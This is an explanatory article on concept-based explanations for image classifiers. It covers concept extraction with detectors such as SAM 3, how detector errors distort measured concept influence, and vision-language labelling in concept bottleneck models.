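# Extracting Concepts from Images and Text to Explain Neural Networks

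## What concept-based explanations are and where the concepts come from

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output using concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise and name. A concept may be an object, part, texture or colour in an image, or a theme in a text. Most research on these explanations deals with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of it deals with images. The research is part of explainable AI, the field that develops ways for people to understand what trained models do.

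Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". A common way to explain the label is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly it affected the result. The map for this photograph is bright over the animal and dark over the grass around it. A concept-based explanation would be that the stripes mattered and the grass did not.

Both explanations rule out the grass, but only the concept-based one shows which property of the animal mattered. Bright pixels on the flank could reflect the stripes, the black and white colouring or the outline of a horse-like body, and a map cannot separate these because they occupy the same place. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the gap between "where" and "what" information. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck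 Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), the scores of different classes can depend heavily on the same area of an image, so a map for "horse" might look much like the map for "zebra".

Maps can also steer people's attention. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study in which participants who saw heat maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies much more often, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background. A classifier may well depend on colour or background, but a highlighted region shows this poorly.

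The extra information takes extra work to get because concepts, unlike pixels, do not come with the image. A person or a tool has to propose a candidate concept, such as "stripes", and then find it in either the photograph or the network.

### The turn from pixels to concepts

Researchers turned to concept-based explanations between about 2017 and 2019, largely because they had come to distrust heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of several networks with random numbers and computed the maps again. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, even though the networks had lost everything they had learned. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM did change, so the problem does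 not affect all heat maps. People also had trouble interpreting the maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found that people using heat maps correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Meanwhile, other work suggested that networks contain something closer to human categories. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched single units inside image networks to objects, parts, textures and colours. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which lets users test concepts they choose. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) then automated the search for concepts with a method called ACE, partly because users may not think of the right concept to test.

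### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is called its activation. A layer with 2,048 units produces an activation of 2,048 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to land close together in this space. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Each probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of "zebra" may rise only because the logit for "horse" fell.

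A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each of its inputs changes slightly. For the function 3x + 2y, it is the pair (3, 2). The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels is the simplest kind of heat map. Several concept methods measure influence by taking the gradient with respect to an activation in the middle of the network instead. A gradient describes only small changes, so it may poorly predict what would happen if the stripes vanished altogether.

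An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, a word or a sentence, and similar items get similar embeddings. Vision-language models learn from images and text together and place both in the same space, so one can compare a photograph of a wheel directly with the phrase "a wheel". The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

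A linear classifier separates points with a flat boundary. It computes w·a + b for a point a and puts the point in the positive class if the result is above zero. The weights w form an arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the positive side. If the classifier is trained to separate the activations of striped images from those of other images, with striped images as the positive class, the arrow points in a direction that represents "stripes".

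Clustering sorts points into groups without labels. The most common method, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, where the user chooses k. It assigns every point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

Precision and recall measure how accurately a detector reports whether something is present. Suppose 40 out of 100 photographs contain a wheel, and a detector reports a wheel in 50 photographs, 36 of which have one. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, which is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Recall is the share of photographs with a wheel that it found, which is 36 out of 40, or 90%.

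A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns a whole class or model. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, derive both from one measurement. They hide a concept in an image and record how far the probability of the class falls, which gives the local score. For the global score, they average the local scores over the 50 images that best match the concept, then divide by the spread of those scores, so that concepts whose effect varies more between images rank lower. In their example of a classifier that labels faces male or female, a high global score for "smiling" would mean that the classifier relies on smiles, which one photograph could hardly establish. However, a concept that raises the probability of the class in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half gets a global score of zero, even though it affects every prediction.

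### The stages of a pipeline

Fel and colleagues find two steps that the methods have in common, extracting concepts and scoring their importance. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, add the interpretation of the concepts and argue that an evaluation should cover the whole process from end to end. A full pipeline therefore has four stages:

1. Obtain the concepts.
2. Measure the influence of each one on the prediction.
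3. Name the concepts and show them to a reader.
4. Check the result.

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano et al., 2026) carries out these stages with a series of ready-made models. Gemma 3, a multimodal language model, proposes concepts for the image as short phrases. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that each phrase applies to, and phrases with no matching pixels are dropped. An inpainting model then paints over the marked region with plausible surroundings. The classifier being explained scores the original image x and the edited image x′, and the concept's influence is the difference f(x) − f(x′) for the class originally predicted. If the score for "police van" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when the wheels are removed, the wheels' influence is 0.35. The concepts need no separate naming step because each began as a phrase. Russo and colleagues evaluated the method by comparing the marked regions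 with reference masks from annotated datasets and measuring how much the removals lowered the classifier's confidence.

A pipeline that begins inside the network has to find concepts before it can name them. It first finds a cluster or a direction in activation space and measures how the logit changes when the activation moves along that direction or loses that component. It then looks for a name, for instance by collecting the inputs that activate the concept most and asking a person or a language model what they have in common.

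Researchers evaluate concept-based explanations in different ways. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, distinguish interpretability (whether people understand the explanation) from faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model computes). They see a tension between the two, because every simplification made for the reader discards part of the computation. Poché and colleagues test whether a reader who has studied the explanations can predict the model's outputs on new inputs, using language models in place of human readers. An explanation that does well on one of these tests could do badly on another.

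### Two sources of concepts

There is no settled definition of a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues listed three desirable properties: each example of a concept should mean something by itself, the examples should resemble one another, and the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept far more broadly, as any function that gives each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), whether or not anyone has a word for it.

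They split the explained model f at a chosen layer and write f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into an activation and g turns the activation into a prediction. A discovery method computes concepts from h(x), while an extractor computes them from x using its own components rather than h.

An extractor, such as an object detector or the pair of models that OCCAM uses, therefore describes only the input. Given the same photograph, it returns the same concepts whether the police van classifier being explained is good or broken. Anything specific to the classifier enters the explanation only when the pipeline measures the concepts' influence on its output. Extractors are practical because they work with models that are available only through a company's interface, and their concepts come with names. But their vocabulary is limited, and Kumar and Ahuja warn that any fixed list of concepts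 may bias the explanation and miss important parts of what the model computes. An open-vocabulary extractor, which accepts any phrase, loosens this limit but doesn't remove it. If a network depends on a faint camera artefact, for example, a language model is unlikely to propose that as a phrase.

Discovery methods look for concepts in the activations, so they need access to the network's internals. TCAV is a special case because the user supplies example images of the concept and the method only has to find the matching direction. ACE and its successors start without labelled concepts and return groups of similar image patches or shared directions. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) call these two variants supervised and unsupervised in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. They note that the unsupervised variant can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but some of its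 results may be uninterpretable, and people still have to label the rest.

The two sources are complementary, and newer systems aim to combine their strengths. For each concept, *ConEx* (2026) aims to provide a direction inside the network, a location in the image and a score for the concept's contribution to the class.

Surveys classify methods by other criteria. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, first ask whether the user can modify the model. If so, the user can build the concepts in, as in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of named concepts and then decides from those alone. If not, the user explains the finished model "post hoc". They then ask whether annotated examples of the concepts exist, and further questions bring the total to nine categories. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations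 to Concepts*, sort methods by whether a concept belongs to a single neuron or to a whole layer. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a pipeline like OCCAM. Poeta and colleagues reviewed papers only up to July 2023, and in their general pipeline the concepts always come from the network's internal representation. For someone choosing a method today, whether they have access to the model's internals is probably the more useful first question.

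### Three ways to be wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues examined the class "police van" in Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier. They found that the wheels, the police logo and the word "Police" were important to the prediction, but the asphalt under the van was not. The same class can illustrate three errors.

**An extractor can report a concept that is not in the input.** For example, a classifier might mislabel a white delivery van with a round company badge on its door as a police van. The extractor reports "police logo". When the pipeline paints over the badge, the "police van" score drops, so the explanation ranks "police logo" first. The badge did affect the score, but it is not a police logo. A reader would conclude that the classifier had good evidence, when it actually mistakes any round badge for a police emblem. Low precision in an extractor causes errors like this. Low recall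 causes errors that are harder to notice, because the pipeline never tests a concept that the extractor missed.

An explanation may name a concept that the model does not use. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van. A segmenter will mark it correctly, and a linear classifier may well be able to detect it from the activations, but this does not show that the logit for "police van" depends on asphalt. Lee, Lanza and Wermter point out that classifiers trained on activations may detect a correlation that the network never uses. Discovery methods can therefore make the same error, even though they start from inside the network. Ruling it out requires changing the concept and checking whether the output changes.

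**The name is wrong.** Suppose a discovery method returns a group of patches that all show blue capitals on white metal, and an annotator calls the group "Police lettering". The patches are in the images, and the classifier does depend on them. But if it responds to any blue capitals on white, a bakery van painted that way would trigger it too, and a reader couldn't tell that from the name. An extractor names the concept before marking its region, as OCCAM does, or at the same time, as an object detector does, so the same confusion appears as a concept that is not in the input.

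These errors need different remedies. A better segmenter will find asphalt more accurately, but asphalt will still be irrelevant. Better influence scores won't correct an annotator's mistaken label.

An explanation can avoid all of these problems and still be incomplete. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a case in which several concepts are mildly related to a prediction but the critical one remains undiscovered. For example, if the classifier relied mainly on the light bar on the roof, but no tool or user had proposed "light bar" as a concept, the wheels and the logo would look like the whole explanation.

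## Finding objects and parts in images with detectors and segmenters

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises in an image and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A segmenter produces a mask of the object's exact pixels. Both are well suited to extracting concepts such as "wheel" or "traffic light" because they output the concept's name and location together. A pipeline that paints over a concept needs its location. Every pipeline must also determine whether the concept is in the image at all, which detectors that accept free text did poorly until recently.

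### From a fixed list of labels to any phrase

Many current detectors follow a 2020 design called DETR ("detection transformer"). An image encoder turns the image into a grid of embeddings, one for each small patch. A second network, the decoder, starts with a fixed number of object queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query uses an operation called attention to gather information from the patches most relevant to it. The queries also exchange information, which helps prevent two of them from detecting the same object. Each query then produces one box and one label, which may be "no object".

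During training, DETR pairs each annotated object with exactly one query, choosing the pairs that give the smallest total error. The leftover queries learn to output "no object". The original DETR recognises only the categories in its training data. COCO, a standard dataset for detectors, has 80 categories, so a detector trained on it could output "truck" but not "police logo".

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list with text. OWLv2, from Google, builds on a vision-language model and predicts a box and an embedding for each image patch. It also embeds the user's phrase and uses the similarity between the two embeddings as the confidence score. Grounding DINO brings in the text earlier, using the representations of image patches and words to update each other before it predicts any boxes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes this approach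 as treating detection as phrase grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to. In phrase grounding, the text usually describes the image, so a model can do well without learning to reject phrases that don't apply.

### How SAM 3 finds a concept

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, combines a DETR-style detector with a segmenter. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model that takes a concept and returns a separate mask for every instance of it. For a still image it works as follows:

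1. The user gives a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or draws a box around an example, or does both. A box can also mark something that the model should exclude.
2. An image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, turn the image and the phrase into embeddings.
3. A fusion encoder adjusts the image embeddings in light of the prompt.
4. A decoder with 200 object queries predicts a box for each query and a score for how well it matches the prompt. An extra input, the presence token, yields one probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image.
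5. The model multiplies each query's score by the presence probability, keeps the results of at least 0.5 and outputs their masks.

In symbols, the score of query i is

P(query i matches) = P(query i matches | concept is in the image) × P(concept is in the image).

If a query matches "wheel" with a score of 0.9 but the presence probability is 0.3, the final score is 0.27 and the model drops the detection. Carion and colleagues separated the two factors because deciding whether a concept is present may require the whole scene, while outlining it is a local task. The object queries are therefore trained to match a concept only on images that contain it. A drawback is that one low presence score suppresses every detection in the image.

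The model encodes the image only once but runs a separate query for each concept, so computation grows with the length of the concept list.

Meta's *SAM 3.1*, a 27 March 2026 update to SAM 3, mainly speeds up video. It tracks up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the frame rate for videos with a moderate number of objects. Little seems to have changed for still images. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran both versions on the same test sets and found that they accepted and rejected prompts at almost identical rates.

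### Measuring detectors

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box or mask fits the true one. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Benchmarks count a prediction as correct if its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5.

Average precision (AP) is the traditional summary score. To compute it for one class, researchers sort all detections by confidence, lower the cut-off step by step, and average the precision over recall levels. They then average over classes, and usually over several IoU thresholds.

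AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. Suppose a detector gives every real wheel a confidence of 0.03 and everything else 0.02. If the boxes fit, its AP is perfect. But it would report no wheels at a cut-off of 0.5, and would report everything as a wheel at 0.01. A concept-based explanation requires a decision about whether each image contains a wheel, and with an open vocabulary nobody can tune a separate cut-off for each phrase. The confidence scores therefore have to be calibrated so that one cut-off works for all concepts.

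For this reason Carion and colleagues ignore predictions with a confidence below 0.5 and use a different measure, classification-gated F1:

cgF1 = 100 × localisation F1 × image-level Matthews correlation.

The localisation part uses only images that contain the concept. It matches predicted masks to true ones and computes 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct masks, FP false ones and FN missed ones. The final value is an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The Matthews correlation ignores the masks and scores only the yes-or-no answer for each image:

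(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

Here the counts are of whole images, and TN is the number of images in which the detector correctly reported nothing. The result is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, and −1 for answers that are always wrong.

### How accurate SAM 3 is

The main test, SA-Co/Gold, pairs about 16,000 images with some 52,000 phrases. In 84% of the pairs, the phrase does not apply to the image. Many of these phrases are "hard negatives", chosen because they are easy to confuse with something in the image. The estimated human score below comes from Carion and colleagues, and the other scores come from a November 2026 comparison in *Open Vision Banana* (2026).

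| System | cgF1 | Matthews correlation | Localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 72.8 | 0.94 | 77.0 |
| SAM 3 with a Llama 3.2 verifier | 61.2 | 0.86 | 70.8 |
| SAM 3 | 54.1 | 0.82 | 66.1 |
| Vision Banana with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 0.84 | 56.0 |
| OWLv2 | 24.6 | 0.57 | 42.0 |
| DINO-X | 21.3 | 0.38 | 55.2 |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 3.3 | 0.15 | 16.2 |

SAM 3 more than doubles the score of OWLv2, the best of the earlier systems. DINO-X produces better masks than OWLv2 but ranks below it because its yes-or-no predictions are worse. Grounding DINO's yes-or-no predictions are only slightly better than chance on this test.

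In two of the systems, a language model determines whether a phrase applies to the image. Vision Banana is an image generator that *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) turned into a segmenter, with Gemini filtering out phrases that don't apply. The verifier in the second row is a version of Llama 3.2 that Carion and colleagues trained to check annotations, and its output replaces SAM 3's presence score. Both systems score slightly higher than SAM 3 alone on the Matthews correlation, so adding a language model as a check is sensible if the pipeline can handle the extra computation.

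SAM 3 leads on SA-Co/Gold partly because about 93% of the benchmark's phrases also occur in its training data, an advantage the older detectors lacked. The gap is smaller on LVIS, an older benchmark with about 1,200 categories. SAM 3 reaches a mask AP of 48.5 there without training on LVIS, compared with 38.5 for DINO-X.

The human score also depends on which annotators are compared. Three people annotated each phrase that applied, and the estimate uses the two who agreed best. On a subset of the data, this method gave a cgF1 of 76.2, but random pairs of annotators reached only 55.5. People differ on whether a "mirror" includes its frame, or whether a particular car is a "Jeep". Some apparent detector errors are therefore disagreements about what the phrase means, and a reader of the explanation may interpret it differently again.

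In a smaller training run, raising the number of hard negatives from 0 to 30 per image lifted the Matthews correlation from 0.44 to 0.68, but localisation F1 hardly changed, from 62.4 to 62.8. Outlining an object and determining whether it is present are evidently separate tasks, so a detector's neat masks are poor evidence that its answers about presence are right.

Specialised images remain difficult. On RF100-VL, a collection of datasets from many specialised fields, SAM 3 had an AP of only 15.2 without extra training, slightly below the small version of Grounding DINO at 15.7. Training on ten examples raised SAM 3's AP to 36.5. Carion and colleagues list aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images as weak points, and Meta gives "platelet" as an example. Explaining a medical classifier will therefore probably require annotating some images first.

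### Concepts and wordings that fail

Performance depends on the kind of concept, even on ordinary photographs. Wu and colleagues gave SAM 3 images that all contained the concept in the prompt and recorded how often it returned at least one detection. The median rate across test sets was 99% for names of things and 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors. It was 2% for "salient object" and "camouflaged object", which describe how something relates to its surroundings, and zero for "edges" and "skeleton".

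The wording of the prompt also affects whether SAM 3 reports an object. On one test set, it accepted "glass" on 93% of the images and "see-through object" on 1%. Yet its internal map of the pixels matching the phrase, read before applying the presence score (the model's estimate of whether the concept is in the image), fitted the true regions almost equally well for both phrases (IoU 0.88 and 0.84). The model had therefore located the glass with either phrase, but the presence score usually blocked the result for "see-through object". When Wu and colleagues fixed the presence score at 1 for "camouflaged object", the IoU on one test set rose from 0.01 to 0.47. Fixing the score is only appropriate when the user already knows that the concept is present, because the model can no longer report that it is absent.

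*Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompts of the form "a photo of a ...", a common template for vision-language models. SAM 3 returned no masks for these prompts on any image tested, but the class name alone worked. A pipeline should therefore use plain nouns and try a synonym before it records a concept as absent. Otherwise, a failed prompt such as "see-through object" would leave glass out of the explanation of a classifier that depends heavily on it.

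Segmenters need to be paired with a language model to handle longer descriptions well. In a test with descriptive phrases from *LLMSeg* (2026), SAM 3 scores about 39 out of 100 alone and about 75 when a language model breaks the request into simple prompts and inspects the masks. A newer segmenter, *Falcon Perception* (2026), handles spatial and relational prompts more cleanly than SAM 3 in side-by-side examples.

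Parts pose an additional problem because they often have no clear border. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) reports that the original SAM, which returns masks without names, struggles where the edges of a part are faint, such as between a camel's neck and body. VLPart, an open-vocabulary model trained on part annotations, misidentified the parts of objects it had not seen in training. Both tools are older than SAM 3, but their failures are a reason to check part concepts by hand, especially for unusual objects.

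### A classifier built on detected regions

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which every explanation depends on a detector. The system is a concept bottleneck model, so it explains its own predictions instead of those of an already trained classifier.

CLIP, a vision-language model, compares the whole image with a fixed list of concepts and keeps the best matches. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the matched concepts in the image, and SAM turns the boxes into masks. The pipeline discards masks that are tiny or cover nearly the whole image, and merges those that overlap heavily. A network then scores each remaining segment on every concept and uses these scores to compute a score for every class. Training keeps the concept scores close to CLIP's own scores for the same segment.

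The logit of a class is a weighted sum of the segments' scores for that class. The network also learns the weights, which add up to one. Suppose a photograph of a gull has two segments. The head has a weight of 0.7 and a score of 4.0 for "gull", and the water has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 1.0. The logit is 0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 3.1, and the head contributes 2.8 of it. The head's contribution is itself a sum with one term for each concept, such as "hooked beak". The explanation consists of the same terms that produced the prediction, so no surrogate model is needed to approximate the classifier.

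Eisenberg and colleagues tested the ranking of segments on 3,000 photographs of birds. Keeping only the top-ranked segment preserved the original prediction in 90.5% of them, compared with 84.8% for the largest segment and 68.2% for a random one. The margin over the largest segment is small. The evidence for the concept names is weaker still, so a user can put more trust in the highlighted region than in the concept attached to it. When the researchers compared the named concepts with annotated bird attributes, the explanations scored 18.4, compared with 17.1 for attaching names to the segments with the most weight and 11.2 for random attributes.

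Eisenberg and colleagues also tested their model on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds so that the background becomes a misleading clue. On the worst combination of bird and background, their model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier concept model they tested and 92.9% for a method that offers no explanations.

This design cannot represent some concepts. An abstract concept such as "festive" or "dangerous" may belong to the whole scene and have no outline. A relation such as "bird above water" involves two segments, but the network scores each segment separately and adds up the results, so no term represents the pair. An absent concept has no segment. If a classifier labels a bicycle "parked" because nobody is riding it, the explanation can highlight the saddle but cannot identify the rider's absence as the reason for the label.

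Detector errors also affect later steps. CLIP's selection always returns some best matches, even if none of the listed concepts is in the image, and Grounding DINO is poor at rejecting phrases that do not apply. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that if the segmenter misses the object or merges it with the background, the error passes to the classifier.

### How detector errors change the measured effect

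Their system builds the concepts into the classifier. For a classifier that is already trained, a simple way to measure a concept's influence is to compare the classifier's average score on images where the detector finds the concept with its average score on the other images. Even random detector errors bias this comparison.

Suppose a concept appears in 300 out of 1,000 images and raises the explained model's score by 0.50 on average. A detector with a recall of 0.8 finds the concept in 240 of those 300 images and misses it in 60. Its false-positive rate is 0.1, so it also reports the concept in 70 of the 700 images that don't contain it.

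The detector therefore reports the concept in 310 images, of which 240 (77.4%) contain it. Of the 690 images without a detection, 60 (8.7%) contain it too. The two groups differ by 68.7 percentage points in how often the concept is really there, when the difference should be 100. So the comparison gives

0.50 × (0.774 − 0.087) = 0.34.

The explanation understates the effect by almost a third. This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to the model's score, both among images that contain the concept and among those that don't. Under the same assumption, dividing 0.34 by 0.687 corrects the estimate, provided the detector's error rates have been measured on a hand-labelled sample.

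Detector errors shrink the measured effect much more for rare concepts. If the concept appears in only 30 of the 1,000 images, the same detector produces 24 correct detections and 97 false ones, and the measured effect falls to about 0.10. A common concept with a true effect of only 0.20 would be measured at 0.14 and rank above the rare one, so detector errors can change the order of the concepts as well as their scores.

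Painting over each detected region, as OCCAM does, keeps missed concepts from contaminating a comparison group, although they still go untested. If painting over a wrongly detected region has no effect on the score, the average effect over the 310 detections is 0.774 × 0.50, or about 0.39.

### Detectors that respond to context

The assumption about unrelated errors fails when a detector responds to the surroundings of an object. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Pixels to Concepts* with edited photographs. For example, they placed a teddy bear in a snowy landscape and asked segmenters to find a "polar bear". SAM 3 accepted such misleading prompts in 7.9% of cases, OWLv2 with SAM in 25.5%, and Grounded SAM 2, which uses Grounding DINO for its boxes, in 98.1%. Liang and colleagues designed the images to mislead, so error rates on ordinary photographs should be lower.

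SAM 3 made far more errors when an object's material was changed. For example, when editing turned a living dove into a crystal sculpture, the misleading prompt was "living dove". SAM 3 accepted prompts of this kind 66.3% of the time. Adding GPT-5.5 to check the masks cut this to 29.2%, but errors caused by context rose from 7.9% to 12.0%.

Such errors can make a concept seem important when the explained model does not use it. For example, a classifier's score for "seaside" might rise by 0.50 when sand is visible but not depend on umbrellas. Half of the images show sand, and umbrellas appear in 20% of images both with and without sand. The detector finds 80% of the umbrellas in both groups, but it also labels some beach tents and windbreaks as umbrellas, so its false-positive rate is 0.30 on images with sand and 0.05 on the others.

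The detector reports an umbrella in 200 of the 500 images with sand and in 100 of the 500 without. Sand is therefore visible in 200 of the 300 images with a detection (67%) and in 300 of the other 700 (43%). The classifier's average score differs between these two groups by 0.50 × (0.667 − 0.429), or about 0.12. Umbrellas would appear in the explanation as evidence for "seaside", although the whole difference comes from the sand.

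Dividing by a correction factor does not help here, because the true effect is zero. Measuring the false-positive rate separately on images with and without sand would reveal the problem, but only if someone suspects that sand is causing the false positives. If umbrellas really were more common on beaches, they would appear to have an effect in this comparison even with a perfect detector, as could happen with the asphalt under a police van.

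## Labelling images with concepts using vision-language models

A vision-language model can compare a whole image with any phrase, including abstract ones such as "festive" that give a detector nothing to draw a box around. Researchers therefore often use one to label unannotated image collections. Most evidence on the accuracy of these labels comes from concept bottleneck models, which need a value for every concept on every training image, making human annotation expensive.

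### Scoring phrases and asking questions

The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn from images with captions. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it between the image and other captions. To score a concept, CLIP encodes the image x and the phrase t, and the score is

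s(x, t) = E_image(x) · E_text(t) / (‖E_image(x)‖ ‖E_text(t)‖).

*V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this score directly as the concept's value. The score takes little computation. For 5,000 images and 100 concepts, CLIP encodes each image and each phrase once, and each of the 500,000 scores is then a simple product of two encodings.

CLIP's cosine similarities fall within a narrow range and are not probabilities. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot et al., 2026) therefore subtracts each concept's mean over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. If "wheel" has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, an image that scores 0.25 gets (0.25 − 0.20)/0.02 = 2.5. The image matches "wheel" unusually well for this dataset, but it may not contain a wheel, since some images would score well above the mean even in a collection without any wheels.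 A yes-or-no label requires a cut-off, and choosing one properly requires some human labels.

The alternative is to question a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small open model, whether each image contained each concept. The answers need no cut-off, but labelling 4,800 training photographs with 112 concepts takes about 540,000 questions. When the model gave no usable answer even after a reminder, the researchers recorded the concept as absent, so some recorded absences are missing answers.

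### Replacing human labels in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has a concept layer and a classifier, which is usually linear. If c_j is the predicted value of concept j, the score of class y is

score(y) = b_y + Σ_j w_yj c_j,

and each term w_yj c_j is one concept's contribution. With human labels, training minimises the classification error plus a weighted error on the concepts. A user who notices that the model has wrongly detected "red breast" on a bird can correct the value and recompute the class.

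Without human labels, the list of concepts usually comes from a language model, which receives the class names and returns features that should help to recognise each class. These lists can be long. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, researchers commonly use 112 human-annotated concepts. The original versions of three automated systems used 370, 723 and at least 2,000, according to Debole and colleagues. The systems obtain the values in different ways:

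- LaBo, which had the longest list, feeds CLIP's similarity scores straight into the linear classifier.
- Label-free CBM trains a concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores for the training images.
- VLG-CBM runs the detector Grounding DINO on the training images and trains the concept layer on the resulting yes-or-no labels. The boxes help to filter out weak detections.
- Post-hoc CBM starts from a network that is already trained. It projects the network's activations onto concept directions, which come from example images or from CLIP's text embeddings, and fits a new linear classifier to the result.

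Post-hoc CBM comes closest to explaining an existing network, although its new classifier may rely on concepts that the original one did not use. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis et al., 2026) reverses the usual order by first discovering concepts inside the network, then using a multimodal language model to name them and label a subset of the images.

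### Agreement with human annotation

Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three labellers with the reference annotations of three datasets, CUB, CelebA and Shapes3D. CelebA has 39 facial attributes, such as "wearing hat". Shapes3D has 42 concepts and consists of computer-generated scenes, each showing a single coloured object. The table gives precision and recall in per cent, averaged over concepts.

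| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The results for CLIP are generous, because the researchers fitted its cut-offs to reference labels from the test set.

All three labellers did worst on Shapes3D, although it looks like the easiest dataset. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models saw few such synthetic images in training. The concept names probably contribute too, because they include eight sizes from "miniscule" to "enormous", and a picture of one object doesn't show where "slightly big" ends and "big" begins.

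The high scores on CUB should be interpreted with caution. The usual 112-concept version uses majority voting to give every photograph of a species the same values, so a labeller can score well by knowing only the species. The question template for LLaVA-Phi3 also has a slot for the image's correct class. A model given the name "northern cardinal" can confirm "red breast" without using the photograph, and that label will be wrong for a female, which is mostly brown.

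In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 312 attributes that annotators had recorded for each individual CUB photograph. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when images with a concept rank above images without it. VLG-CBM scored 19.5 out of 100, compared with 23.1 to 31.6 for earlier models trained on human concept labels. The attributes are evidently hard to predict even with human labels, but Grounding DINO's near-perfect agreement in the table is still far too favourable. On Flower102 and Food101, every image is given the concept list of its class, and several models trained on those lists scored above 95, which a model can do by recognising the class.

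In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) measured how well the finished models predict concepts. They added Derma, a dataset of about 10,000 skin lesion images whose concepts are seven lesion types. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with a concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

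| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on all training images | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The automated models were close to guessing on skin lesions, where a reliable explanation would matter most.

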